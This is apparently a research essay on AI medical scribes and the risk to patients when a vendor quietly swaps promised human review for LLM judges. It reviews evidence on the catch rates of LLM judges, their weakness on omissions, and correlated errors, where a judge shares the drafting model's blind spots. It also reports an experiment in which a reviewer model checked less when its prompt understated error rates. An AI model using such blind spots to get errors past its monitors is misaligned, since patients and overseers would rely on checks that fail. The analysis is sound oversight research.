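So we can't assume that a vendor's reviewers would catch 91% of the clinically significant errors in today's notes. They might do worse because the errors are better disguised, or better because there are fewer to find. There is little newer evidence, and in September 2026 O'Kane and colleagues still used Zhou's figures to show that human review makes a difference.

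Some vendors and hospitals still pair AI drafts with human scribes. I.M. Matters' *Ambient documentation appears to reduce clinician workload* (2025) describes such a programme at a Massachusetts health system, where clinicians did less work after hours and finished their notes faster. Clinicians could see these benefits even if the scribes weren't catching errors.

### Why omissions are harder to spot than false statements

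A reviewer can catch a false statement by checking what the note says against the recording, but to find an omission she has to go through the consultation and check whether everything that matters is in the note. She also has to decide whether the software was right to leave something out, since a good note doesn't include small talk.

In simulations that O'Kane and colleagues cite, clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft. Listening to a 15-minute visit takes 7.5 minutes even at double speed, so a reviewer who spends 4.5 minutes on the note can't have heard the whole visit.

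Zhou's data fit this explanation. Missing words rose from 34.7% of the errors in the software's drafts to 37.7% after the transcriptionists' corrections and 40.5% in the signed notes. This is only weak support, because the increases are small and many of the missing words were unimportant.

Omissions are also more common than inventions in AI notes. The review *Artificial Intelligence (AI) – Powered Documentation Systems in Healthcare* reports that Kernberg and colleagues found an average of 23.6 errors per case in notes written by ChatGPT-4, and that 86% of the errors were omissions. O'Kane and colleagues cite other research with much lower rates, in which software invented 1.47% of the sentences in its notes and wrongly left out 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts. The researchers rated 44% of the inventions but only 16.7% of the omissions as major, meaning that they could change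 the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

The rate of invented sentences is measured against the note, while the rate of omissions is measured against the transcript, which is usually much longer. Suppose, for illustration, that a visit produces a transcript of 150 sentences and a note of 30. The note would then contain about 0.4 invented sentences and omit about five transcript sentences that mattered. The major errors alone would come to about 0.2 inventions and 0.9 omissions per visit. On these assumptions, a reviewer who perfectly checked every sentence in the note but never went back to the recording would still miss about four-fifths of the major errors.

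### How clinicians do when the software is wrong

Hospitals also use language models to draft replies to patients' messages, and a clinician should read each draft before sending it. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a test by Chen and colleagues in which GPT-4 answered 100 hypothetical messages from cancer patients. About 7% of the drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death.

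In everyday use, most clinicians don't seem to rubber-stamp the drafts. In a pilot by Afshar and colleagues, which Hu and colleagues also review, clinicians used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. In another pilot, doctors with access to drafts spent longer reading messages than before. These results are encouraging, but they don't show whether any of the few drafts sent nearly unchanged were dangerous. A doctor could also rewrite the greeting and soften the tone but leave the wrong advice in place.

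The simplest way to measure how often people catch errors is to plant some. Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. The least experienced fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

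The review *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias, but warns against applying the figures directly to practice, partly because the AI product was imaginary. The result is still worrying for anyone buying human review, because many of the radiologists followed the suggestion even though they had the image in front of them, while a scribe without the recording has no source to check.

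Hudes's *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?* describes a newer experiment with more doctors, reported in a 2026 preprint (a paper not yet peer reviewed). The 225 physicians received AI advice on written cases from neurological intensive care. They made a harmful decision 49.4% of the time when the researchers steered the advice towards a harmful choice, compared with 2.0% when the researchers left it alone. Only two of the 225 detected the manipulation.

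Two out of 225 is the wrong number to use as a catch rate, because a doctor can reject bad advice because she disagrees with it, without suspecting that anyone has tampered with it. The doctors avoided the harmful choice in about half of the targeted decisions. The researchers also designed the advice to cause a particular mistake, and a scribe's ordinary errors may be less persuasive.

Some training in AI doesn't seem to be enough to keep doctors from being misled by its errors. In a trial summarised by NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy worked through six fictitious cases with optional help from ChatGPT. The researchers planted clinically significant errors in the suggestions shown to half of the physicians, and that group reasoned significantly worse.

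Not every experiment has turned out this way. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, reports that physicians' diagnostic accuracy held steady even when a language model gave them bad advice with a convincing explanation. Laypeople's accuracy fell by about 21%. Perhaps the physicians found these cases easier, or were surer of their own judgement, in which case a vendor's reviewer should do better the more she knows about the subject. (A vendor that replaces nurses with general typists has kept human review, but may have lost much of this protection.)

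All of these experiments tested doctors making decisions, whereas a vendor's reviewer compares a text with a recording. Her task is easier in one respect, because she can find the right answer by listening to the recording. We shouldn't take 50% or 20% as the catch rate for scribes' notes, though automation bias probably makes her miss some errors too.

### When the reviewer notices the error and it still gets through

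In 2025 a patient in London who didn't have diabetes received an invitation to a diabetic screening. Fortune (2025) traced the invitation to a summary in his medical record by Annie, an AI tool from Anima Health. He had gone to hospital with severe tonsillitis, but the summary omitted this and listed diabetes and suspected heart disease instead. It also included a made-up address for the hospital.

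A member of staff had checked this summary. Matthew Noble, speaking for the NHS, said the reviewer spotted problems in the draft but got distracted and saved the original version instead of the corrected one. He called the incident a one-off human error and said the practice made limited use of supervised AI.

We have only the NHS's account of what the reviewer did, and we can't tell from one case how often this happens. If the account is right, the reviewer was honest, had the right document and recognised that the draft was wrong, but her catch rate on that summary was still zero because none of her corrections reached the record. An audit that checked only whether a qualified person had opened the file would have passed it. The error was discovered because the patient received a strange letter and then looked at his notes with a nurse.

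### The standard that a substitute should meet

Human reviewers miss errors, and notes that people write without AI are also imperfect. O'Kane and colleagues cite a direct comparison in which AI was less likely than clinicians to leave information out, but more likely to invent it. They also cite a study of nurses in which 50.5% of the patient problems that came up in conversation were never recorded.

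Software that might replace a vendor's reviewers should be compared with what those reviewers actually catch. The vendor could give the same drafts to both, with the reviewers working at their normal pace. It should count serious errors separately from trivial ones, and omissions separately from false statements. Otherwise, software that fixed every typo but overlooked every missing symptom could score higher overall than a careful reviewer.

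The vendor's current staff are a suitable standard only if they do the review that the vendor promised, with the recording and enough time to listen to it. If they already do little more than glance at the work, almost any software could match them, and the vendor could truthfully report that automation had made no difference to quality.

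## Can an automated reviewer do the job as well?

On some checking tasks, LLM judges now agree with doctors almost as well as doctors agree with one another, so a vendor could replace its human reviewers in good faith. But most of the research measures how often the software and a doctor would give a document the same score, not how many dangerous errors the software would catch.

### How an LLM judge checks a note

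Suppose a patient tells her doctor that she stopped taking metoprolol, a heart drug, two weeks ago because it made her dizzy. The AI scribe's draft says she "continues metoprolol". To check the draft, the vendor's system sends the judge a prompt containing the source (here, a transcript of the visit), the draft and a rubric. The rubric lists criteria such as accuracy, completeness and organisation, and explains what a good or bad score on each means. Some vendors might also include a few human-scored notes as examples.

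The judge returns a score for each criterion, usually with a short reason, or just a pass or fail. In this case it should give the draft a low score for accuracy and point to the line about stopping the drug. The system then compares the score with a threshold. If the threshold is 4 out of 5, a note that scores 4 or higher goes to the hospital, and one that scores lower goes to a person or back to the drafting software for another attempt.

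The vendor chooses the threshold. A strict one stops more bad notes but also more good ones, and someone has to check every note it stops. A vendor that has let its reviewers go has nobody to do this, so it has a reason to choose a lenient threshold. Scoring a note also doesn't correct it. A human reviewer who notices the metoprolol error fixes it, whereas a judge's low score helps only if the note is then corrected or withheld.

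Other judges check a document one statement at a time. The review *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, VeriFact, which splits a summary of a hospital stay into separate statements. It searches the patient's record for relevant passages, and a language model decides whether the record supports each statement. Its developers compared it with clinicians on 13,290 statements, which took the clinicians 1,618 hours to label. In its best configuration, VeriFact agreed with them on 92.7% of whole sentences and 88.8% of smaller claims. The clinicians agreed with one another 66.6% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the type of statement.

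This method is well suited to finding invented details, such as an examination that never happened, because the record doesn't support them. It can't find omissions, such as a missing symptom, because it checks only the statements in the summary. VeriFact also marked many statements by human doctors as unsupported because the doctors knew things that nobody had written down.

### The case for automated review

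*Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested automated judges on AI-written summaries of patients' past visits, which a doctor might read before an appointment. Seven physicians had scored the summaries on nine qualities, including accuracy and thoroughness. The judges received the same notes, summaries and rubric as the physicians.

The best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, reached an intraclass correlation of 0.818 with the physicians on a test set of 40 summaries. This statistic measures how closely raters' scores match, and 1 is a perfect match. Human raters had reached 0.867 among themselves when the researchers developed the rubric. Replacing one of the physicians with the judge did not significantly change the panel's overall agreement.

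The judge took an average of 22 seconds per summary, compared with about 600 for a physician, and cost about five cents. At that price, scoring the 70,000 notes that Augmedix delivered each week would have cost about $3,500. But the 0.818 figure compares the physicians' median score with the median of seven runs of the judge, so a vendor that ran it only once per note might get less reliable scores.

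A newer study, *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (Collaco, Wood and colleagues, 2026), tested a judge on real exchanges between surgical patients at the Mayo Clinic and an AI assistant that answers questions such as when to stop eating before an operation. Two physicians classified each of 1,285 exchanges as correct or incorrect, and settled disagreements by discussion. "Incorrect" included incomplete answers and needless advice to call emergency services. The judge then classified the same exchanges, using the question, the answer, details of the operation and approved medical guidance. It did not affect the patients' care.

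The judge and the physicians agreed on 93.4% of the exchanges. The judge flagged 322 (90.2%) of the 357 answers the physicians had rated incorrect, along with 50 of the 928 correct answers. If the hospital had held back every flagged answer, the share of answers reaching patients that were incorrect would have fallen from about 28% to 4%, but someone would have had to deal with the 372 held answers.

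Automated judges also occasionally notice things that people miss. Genovese and colleagues describe a study of medical question-answering in which a judge spotted drugs that didn't belong in an answer about asthma after human reviewers had overlooked them. Automated judges don't get tired, and a vendor can have them read every note in full.

Collaco and colleagues nonetheless say that automated judges should assist physicians rather than replace them, by screening large numbers of answers and sending the doubtful ones to a doctor. They tested one assistant in one health system, and they warn that a different model, prompt or task could give different results. A vendor that cited them to justify removing its human reviewers would be ignoring the paper's main recommendation.

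### What agreement with doctors leaves out

Suppose 10 notes in every 1,000 contain a dangerous error. An automated judge that passed every note without reading it would agree with a perfect human reviewer on 990 notes, or 99%, and catch none of the errors. Real judges do much better, but when errors are rare, a judge can still have a high agreement rate and catch few of them.

Researchers often correct for chance agreement with a statistic called Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The blind judge in the example would have a kappa of 0. In one study of discharge summaries and patient education, a judge agreed with experts 80% of the time, but its kappa was 0.59. But kappa treats all disagreements within a category alike, so a judge could have a high kappa and still miss the few errors that would kill someone.

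o3-mini's figure of 0.818 has a similar limitation. Accuracy is only one of the nine qualities in the rubric, so much of a judge's agreement can come from recognising good organisation and concise writing. Forty summaries are also too few to show how a judge handles rare errors. If one summary in 50 contained a dangerous mistake, a set of 40 would probably contain one or none.

Even a test designed around dangerous errors needs to include many of them. An automated reviewer that catches 86% of dangerous errors overall has about a 5% chance of catching all 20 in a test of 20, so a vendor could report a perfect result for a reviewer that misses about one in seven.

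The Mayo Clinic's 90.2% is close to a real catch rate, since it is the share of incorrect answers that the judge flagged. But it counts vague answers together with unsafe ones. The researchers examined the 50 correct answers that the judge had flagged and found that it had often applied a stricter standard than the physicians, for example by marking an answer as not specific enough. They didn't do the same for the 35 incorrect answers it had passed, which are the ones a hospital would most want to know about.

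Comparing this 90.2% with the 91% of clinically significant errors that transcriptionists removed from dictated notes doesn't show which reviewer is better. The transcriptionists corrected mistakes in text that a doctor had composed, while the Mayo judge decided whether a chatbot's answer was acceptable.

#### Judges are weaker on omissions and harm

Genovese and colleagues also describe a study by Diekmann and colleagues, who compared five judges with experts on 1,080 answers to patients' questions. On average, the judges gave the same label as the experts 97.6% of the time for whether an answer agreed with the scientific consensus, 70% for how much harm it could do, and 68.2% for whether something was missing. One judge agreed with the experts only 13% of the time on whether something was missing.

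Most of the answers were fine, so even the 97.6% might partly reflect judges calling everything fine. To test this, the researchers wrote 35 plausible answers that contradicted the consensus, and the judges caught almost all of them. So these judges seem good at finding false medical claims but much less dependable at finding omissions. That makes them poorly suited to checking AI scribes, which leave out information more often than they invent it.

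Automated judges can also miss invented facts. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of clinical summaries in which judges detected invented facts poorly and in some cases matched experts' scores less closely than an older measure of text similarity did. It also cites a study in which a judge validating medical concepts had a kappa of 0.78 on the original concepts but only 0.24 after the researchers altered them. A vendor that tested its judge only on ordinary notes wouldn't discover such a weakness.

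### How often do researchers check the judge?

*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) found 49 studies. Thirteen involved no human experts in validating the judge, and the other 36 typically involved three. Of all 49 studies, 36 did not test for bias, such as a preference for longer answers or for text by a related model.

None of the 49 studies tested whether the judge could tell a life-threatening error from a minor one, or whether its performance held up over time. Companies often update their models without notice, so a vendor that tested its judge in January may be running a different one by June. Only one study had put a judge into routine use, which suggests that most researchers weren't proposing to let these tools work unsupervised.

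The other review, by Li, Li and colleagues, covered 134 studies. Simple agreement with experts ranged from 66% to 96% across 13 studies, with a median of 83%, and kappa ranged from 0.59 to 0.88 across 10. Judges tended to do best on narrow tasks with explicit criteria and worse on open-ended ones such as assessing a counsellor's reply.

These ranges are so wide that a hospital can learn little about a particular product from the claim that "LLM judges agree with experts." The agreement rate also depends on which experts the judge is compared with. In one study, the same judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51% of the time, and a vendor could truthfully advertise the 83% figure.

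Low agreement with doctors doesn't always mean an automated judge is wrong, because doctors disagree with one another about difficult cases. Li, Akhtar and colleagues cite MedHELM, a large test in which a panel of automated judges had an intraclass correlation of 0.47 with clinicians, while the clinicians had only 0.43 among themselves. When experts disagree this much, agreement with them is a poor measure of accuracy. A better test would use errors that nobody disputes, such as a wrong dose or a missing allergy.

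Both reviews cover only published research, so a vendor may have validated its judge thoroughly and kept the results private. But a hospital can't assume this, since even researchers studying these judges often didn't validate them.

### When the judge shares the writer's mistakes

A second reader is useful because she might notice what the first one missed. Language models tend to make correlated errors, so they are less useful in this role.

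*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* uses multiple-choice questions to measure how often models choose the same wrong answer. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Choosing at random among the three wrong answers would have given 33%. On another leaderboard with more answer choices, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

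When one of these models graded another, it marked a wrong answer as right if it would have given that answer itself. Each judge therefore overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company. It also underrated better models, because it marked down correct answers to questions it would have got wrong.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, nine models graded other models' written answers to exam-style questions without an answer key. One of Alibaba's Qwen models marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of the answers from one of Meta's Llama models. Yet the Llama model had scored higher than the smaller Qwen on a multiple-choice version of the questions, 51% to 41%. All nine graders gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers accounted for how accurate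 the graded models were.

#### Nine judges that were worth about two

A vendor might try to solve this by using several judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each model read a short text and decided whether a second statement followed from it, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had already answered each item, and Kohli treated the majority's answer as correct.

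The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine together carried about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. (The ten judges that Hossain and colleagues tested were equivalent to 3.5.) The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. If the judges had made their errors independently, the vote would have been right about 94% of the time.

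All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, or 5.1%. If their errors had been independent, there would have been fewer than one such item. All nine gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them. So when a vendor says that several AI reviewers approved a note, their agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds. The first five judges provided 90% of the panel's information, and adding the other four barely helped. People share errors too, but less so, with human annotators scoring 5.8 on the measure that gave the models 2.2.

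#### Does this carry over to clinical notes?

None of these three studies used clinical notes. In the first two, the judges mostly had to know the answers already, whereas a judge checking a note can look in the transcript, so I expect errors to be less correlated there. For example, two models that share a false belief about metoprolol can both still read that the patient stopped taking it.

Kohli's task is closer to reviewing medical notes, since deciding whether a statement follows from a text is much like checking a sentence in a note against the transcript. But he deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so a "wrong" answer was sometimes one that a large minority of people had chosen. Whether a patient still takes a drug is usually clearer. The 5.1% therefore does not estimate the share of errors in medical notes that nine judges would miss.

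The clinical evidence is mixed. At the Mayo Clinic, the assistant and the judge both ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge still flagged 90% of the incorrect answers. But the judge also had medical guidance that the assistant hadn't retrieved, and without a second judge from another company, we can't tell whether shared errors explain some of the 35 incorrect answers it missed. In the study by Croxford and colleagues, GPT-4o rated its own summaries more harshly than a judge from the French company Mistral did.

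Li, Akhtar and colleagues warn of "shared ignorance", where the writer and the judge both miss an error and their agreement looks like confirmation. They sensibly recommend a judge from a different family of models, though 27 of their 49 studies relied only on GPT models. But a judge from any company will still pass an error that is already in the transcript, whereas a person listening to the recording could catch it.

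Most of these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes, both as writers and as judges, but their remaining mistakes may be more alike.

### Where hospitals already accept automated review

#### Blood tests that no person looks at

Many hospital laboratories use autoverification, in which software releases routine blood results to the patient's record without a technologist looking at them. The software holds any result that breaks a rule the laboratory has written. For example, it may check whether the analyser passed its latest quality control, whether the result is within a set range, and whether it has changed implausibly since the patient's last test.

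Suppose a patient's potassium was 4.1 yesterday and is 7.0 today. A real rise that large could stop her heart, but damaged blood cells in the sample can also release potassium and produce a false reading. The software holds the result, and a technologist looks at the sample and may ask for a new one.

The College of American Pathologists, which accredits laboratories, expects each one to validate its autoverification rules before using them and to retest the rules after any change that could affect them. The laboratory's computer system must record which results the software released on its own. Staff must also be able to switch autoverification off quickly if something goes wrong.

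The rules still miss some errors. If a nurse labels a tube with the wrong patient's name and the results look normal, the software may release them. But the laboratory knows what its rules check for and can add a rule if it finds a gap. An LLM judge has no list of rules to inspect. Its prompt may include an instruction to look for dosing errors, but only testing will show how many it finds, so it needs more testing than a set of laboratory rules does.

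#### AI in breast screening

In many European countries, two radiologists read every screening mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could reduce this work. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary double reading or to AI-supported reading, in which software gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read the mammograms with lower scores, and two read those with the highest. The radiologists also had the software's marks to help them.

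The AI-supported process cut the number of readings by 44% and found more cancers. But finding more cancers doesn't show how many it missed, so the researchers followed the women for two years and counted interval cancers, which appear after a clear screening and before the next one. *The Lancet* published the results in January 2026. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the double-reading group. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was no worse, and it did. AI-supported screening detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for double reading, with about the same rate of false alarms.

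MASAI is good evidence for using software to replace some human review, but not for removing people entirely, because at least one radiologist still read every mammogram. The trial tested only one AI system in one country, so another hospital would need to check that the system worked as well with its own equipment and radiologists.

Research on medical notes lacks a measure of success like the trial's. The trial's two-year follow-up could reveal a cancer that both the software and a radiologist had overlooked, which checking whether they agreed could not. Follow-up may never reveal an omission from a note. If a patient has a heart attack months after an AI scribe left out her chest pain, her doctors may have no reason to suspect the note.

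### What a secret substitution lacks

Laboratories and the Swedish screening programme tested the automated process on the work it would do, and had people handle the cases most likely to go wrong. A vendor could do the same with an LLM judge by comparing it with the vendor's own reviewers as described above, repeating the test whenever the model changed, and sending doubtful notes to a person.

A vendor that secretly replaces promised human review with an automated reviewer is less likely to test that reviewer carefully. The vendor can't ask the hospital to help decide which errors matter, or publish results that would expose the change. It also has less to lose by skipping the tests, because nobody outside the company knows there is an automated reviewer to test. Even so, a vendor might have an excellent automated reviewer and hide it because customers pay more for human review.

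Secrecy also affects the people who use the notes. A doctor who receives an autoverified potassium result can find out that no technologist looked at it and ask for a repeat if it doesn't fit the patient. But a doctor who wrongly believes that a scribe checked a note doesn't know to take the same care. Even an automated reviewer as good as the scribe might miss different errors, and the doctor won't know which ones to look for.

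The records matter most when a check turns out to have been faulty. A laboratory that discovers a six-month-old fault in one of its rules can list the results that the software released during that time and recheck them. A hospital needs a similar list if its vendor discovers that the judge has been overlooking stopped medications. But a vendor that has been passing the judge off as a person may have recorded every one of those notes as reviewed by a human.

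## How much does the customer's risk rise?

A hospital can estimate the added risk by following errors from the draft to the signed note:

Errors reaching patients = errors in the drafts × the vendor reviewer's miss rate × the clinician's miss rate

Zhou and colleagues found 468 clinically significant errors in the drafts of the dictated notes they examined. Transcriptionists missed 41 of these errors (8.8%), and doctors then missed 21 of those 41 (51%).

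If the vendor had secretly stopped using transcriptionists and the doctors had still caught 49% of the errors that reached them, about 240 errors would have stayed in the signed notes, 11 times as many as actually did. The rate would have risen from about one error in every ten notes to slightly more than one per note. Only the first row of the table below comes from the study; the others use assumed catch rates.

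| Who checks the notes | Vendor's catch rate | Doctors' catch rate | Errors left | Compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcriptionist, then doctor | 91% | 49% | 21 | – |
| Doctor only, checking as before | 0% | 49% | 240 | 11 times |
| Doctor only, checking less because of the promise | 0% | 25% | 351 | 17 times |
| Doctor only, warned and checking harder | 0% | 80% | 94 | 4.5 times |
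| Weaker automated reviewer, then doctor | 70% | 49% | 72 | 3.4 times |
| Stronger automated reviewer, then doctor | 95% | 49% | 12 | 0.6 times |

An automated reviewer has to catch about 91% of the errors to match these transcriptionists. A reviewer that catches 70% misses 30% of the errors, compared with the 9% the transcriptionists missed. If it catches 95%, it leaves fewer errors than they did, so patients would be better off even if the vendor had kept the change secret.

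If doctors keep catching the same share of errors, the elevenfold rise depends only on the share that the vendor's transcriptionists used to catch. The number of errors in the drafts and the doctors' catch rate both cancel out of the comparison. If the transcriptionists had caught only half of the errors, removing their review would have doubled the risk. A hospital's risk therefore rises by the largest factor when the human review it loses was excellent.

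To estimate the number of extra errors, the hospital needs to know how many errors the drafts contain. If the drafts of 120,000 notes a year contained 6,000 clinically significant errors, or one for every 20 notes, the same miss rates would leave about 270 errors uncorrected if transcriptionists review the drafts and about 3,070 if they don't.

It should also do the sum separately for each type of document. In Zhou's discharge summaries the transcriptionists cut the errors from 248 to 13, so losing them would have multiplied the risk by 19. For office notes and operation reports the figure is about 8. (Only 11 to 17 errors were left in each group after transcription, so part of the difference may be chance.)

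### Would the doctors really catch 49%?

The doctors' 49% is the least certain number in the calculation because it covers only errors the transcriptionists had missed. Doctors might catch more of the errors in a raw draft, where some may be larger and easier to notice. In *EduPanel* (2026), an experiment on rating teaching videos, experts noticed 29% of the planted AI ratings that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off.

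*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 AI drafts that found one fabrication, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Of the six physicians who worked from that draft, five removed the error and the least experienced left it in. We can't estimate a catch rate from a single error, but the result is consistent with doctors catching more than half of blatant errors.

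The doctors would have needed to catch about 96% of the errors in the raw drafts to make up for the missing transcriptionist. If they had caught 75%, 117 errors would have remained. If they had caught 90%, 47 would have remained, more than twice the original 21.

The doctors in Zhou's study would also have noticed if human review had stopped, because the raw drafts averaged 38 errors of all kinds per note, compared with two after a transcriptionist had edited them. Today's AI scribes write fluent drafts even without a reviewer, so the assumption that clinicians carry on as before is more realistic now than it would have been in 2016. However, the number of errors per note has probably fallen.

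An average catch rate can also hide large differences between clinicians. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports the share of words that physicians changed in 960 AI drafts. One physician changed an average of 1.9% of the words and another 69.3%, and physicians left 143 of the drafts unedited. Some of the unedited drafts may have needed no changes, and a physician can change many words without fixing anything important. Suppose half of a hospital's doctors catch 98% of errors and the other half catch none. The average is still 49%, and about 240 of Zhou's 468 errors get through, almost all of them in the second group's notes.

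### Weighting the errors by severity

The formula so far treats a wrong appointment date and a wrong insulin dose as equal. A hospital can apply it once for each level of severity, multiply each result by a weight for that level, and add the weighted results.

Suppose the drafts contain 900 minor errors and 100 serious ones, and the hospital decides that a serious error is 20 times as bad as a minor one. A human reviewer catches 90% of both kinds, leaving 90 minor and 10 serious errors, for a weighted harm of 90 + (10 × 20) = 290. An automated reviewer catches 95% of the minor errors but only 45% of the serious ones, leaving 45 minor and 55 serious errors, for a weighted harm of 45 + (55 × 20) = 1,145. Both reviewers catch 90% of all errors, but the automated one leaves about four times as much weighted harm.

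Any choice of weight is open to argument. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, avoids the choice by calculating the break-even time for fixing an error, which is the time saved per task divided by the extra errors per task. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks, the break-even time is 18 / 0.03 = 600 minutes, so the tool is worth using only if an error takes less than ten hours to fix.

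A hospital can do the same with money. Suppose a vendor offers $2 off each note in return for automated review, and the formula predicts two extra serious errors per 1,000 notes. The hospital saves $1,000 per extra error, so the offer makes sense only if a serious error costs the hospital and the patient less than that in total. The hospital might well accept the offer for appointment letters and refuse it for chemotherapy notes. If the vendor switches to automated review secretly, the hospital never gets this choice, and it still pays full price, so it gets nothing in return for any extra errors.

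### What happens when clinicians believe the promise

In the table, doctors who know that nobody has checked the draft do much better than doctors who think somebody has. Lijo's mathematical model of checking shows why the belief might matter so much.

In the model, a reader who spends V minutes looking for an error finds it with probability 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find one. She stops when the expected saving from another minute of checking is less than that minute is worth. If she believes errors are m times rarer than they are, she checks for κ × ln(m) fewer minutes and lets through m times as many.

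A doctor who doesn't know that a review that caught 91% of errors has stopped believes errors are about 11 times rarer than they are. The model therefore predicts that she will let through 11 times as many errors as a doctor who knows. This increase is the same as in the table and has the same cause. She checks as if the transcriptionist were still there. If she knew the review had stopped, she would check each note for about 2.4κ minutes longer and bring errors back down to the old level. If κ is one minute, that is about two and a half minutes per note.

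So in this model the whole increase comes from the false belief, and a disclosed switch to automation would take more of the doctor's time instead of harming patients. The model is too optimistic for clinical notes because it assumes that a reader who looks long enough will find any error, but a doctor without the recording can't find what she has forgotten. It also assumes at most one important error per draft, and Zhou's drafts averaged about two. The 80% in the table is a guess at what a warned doctor might manage in practice.

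Lijo also ran an experiment in which an AI model checked briefs written by another AI against company filings. When the prompt understated the drafter's error rate by a factor of ten, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. The experiment tested only one model, with explicit costs in its prompt, and Lijo warns that the result is not direct evidence about people. But a vendor's automated reviewer may also check less if its prompt describes the drafts as highly accurate.

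#### Experiments with human checkers

The evidence on people points the same way but is more mixed. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) asked 42 students to look for defects in pictures of circuit boards. Half worked alone. The others checked boards after a robot, which marked every defect correctly for three rounds and then missed five in the fourth. The students working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five defects and the others found 3.3, so the students who had learned to trust the robot missed about twice as many.

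The students following the robot still searched almost all of each board, took their time, and rated their effort as high. The researchers suspect they paid less attention to what they saw. If clinicians do the same, a hospital couldn't detect it from how long they keep a note open, and the clinicians might not notice it themselves.

An older laboratory study came closer to a doctor's task because its participants looked for errors in a document. The second checker spent less time and missed more errors when the first had been highly reliable, but not when the first had been less reliable. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) describes this study and reports two new experiments in which people searched images resembling mammograms for a hidden letter.

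In the second experiment, the second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from a colleague. They spent 7.0 seconds per image, compared with 8.9 for the first inspectors and 7.6 for people working alone. The 0.6-second gap between the second inspectors and people working alone could easily be chance. Second checkers cut their effort substantially in an earlier study, in which participants had other tasks to do at the same time. Cymek suggests that this heavier workload may explain why the results differed. A doctor signing notes between appointments is more like the busy participants.

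The last round of this experiment resembles a vendor that silently stops reviewing. The colleague's marks disappeared, and the second inspectors found an average of 3.1 of the nine targets unaided. When the researchers combined their finds with those of first inspectors who had really searched, the total was 6.1. Two people were much better than one, even if the second was a little complacent. When a vendor silently drops its reviewer, the hospital loses the first search while its own checkers remain complacent.

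These second inspectors searched slightly more of each image in the last round, probably because they noticed that the marks had stopped, a clue that doctors lack.

Hospitals already use some second checks that add little. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, cites observations in which nurses did more than 90% of the required double checks on medicines, but only about 1% of the checks were fully independent. In most of the checks, the second nurse had already heard or seen the first one's answer, and these checks didn't significantly reduce medication errors. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, which draws on observations of nurses, calls such checks "performative at best". One nurse asked why she should repeat the whole process for a dose that had been right on Wednesday.

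None of these studies measured clinicians who wrongly believed that a vendor had reviewed their notes. The 25% in the table is an assumption, and it may be too pessimistic. Zhou's doctors presumably knew that transcriptionists edited their notes, so their 49% would already include some misplaced trust.

### When the reviewer has a blind spot

Multiplying miss rates works only if each rate describes the errors that reach that reviewer. Language models often share errors, as Kohli and others have shown, so an automated reviewer may be very good at catching most errors but fail to catch the ones the drafting software tends to make.

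A simple way to allow for this is to divide the errors into two groups. A share b lies in the reviewer's blind spot, where it misses everything. On the rest it has an ordinary miss rate, q. Its overall miss rate is then

b + (1 − b) × q

Suppose that 2% of outputs are wrong, q is 10% and b is 30%. In 1,000 outputs, 20 are wrong, and six of these are in the blind spot. All six get through, along with 10% of the other 14, for a total of 7.4 errors, or 0.74% of outputs. A hospital that knew only that q was 10% would have expected two errors to get through, or 0.2% of outputs.

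Even if the vendor improves its reviewer until q is zero, six errors still get through. Adding a second automated reviewer with the same blind spot only reduces the total from 7.4 to about 6.1. A person who misses 25% of all errors but has no such blind spot lets through five, even though she looks much worse than this software in a test of ordinary errors.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of payments under the American food-benefit programme, has the same kind of ceiling. When AI flagged 60% of the errors it could in principle detect, AI-only review met the simulation's target in 17 jurisdictions. Flagging all of them raised the number to only 21, because the AI still couldn't detect other types of error. Combining the AI with ordinary review, which also examines cases the AI hasn't flagged, met the target in 25 jurisdictions even at the 60% rate.

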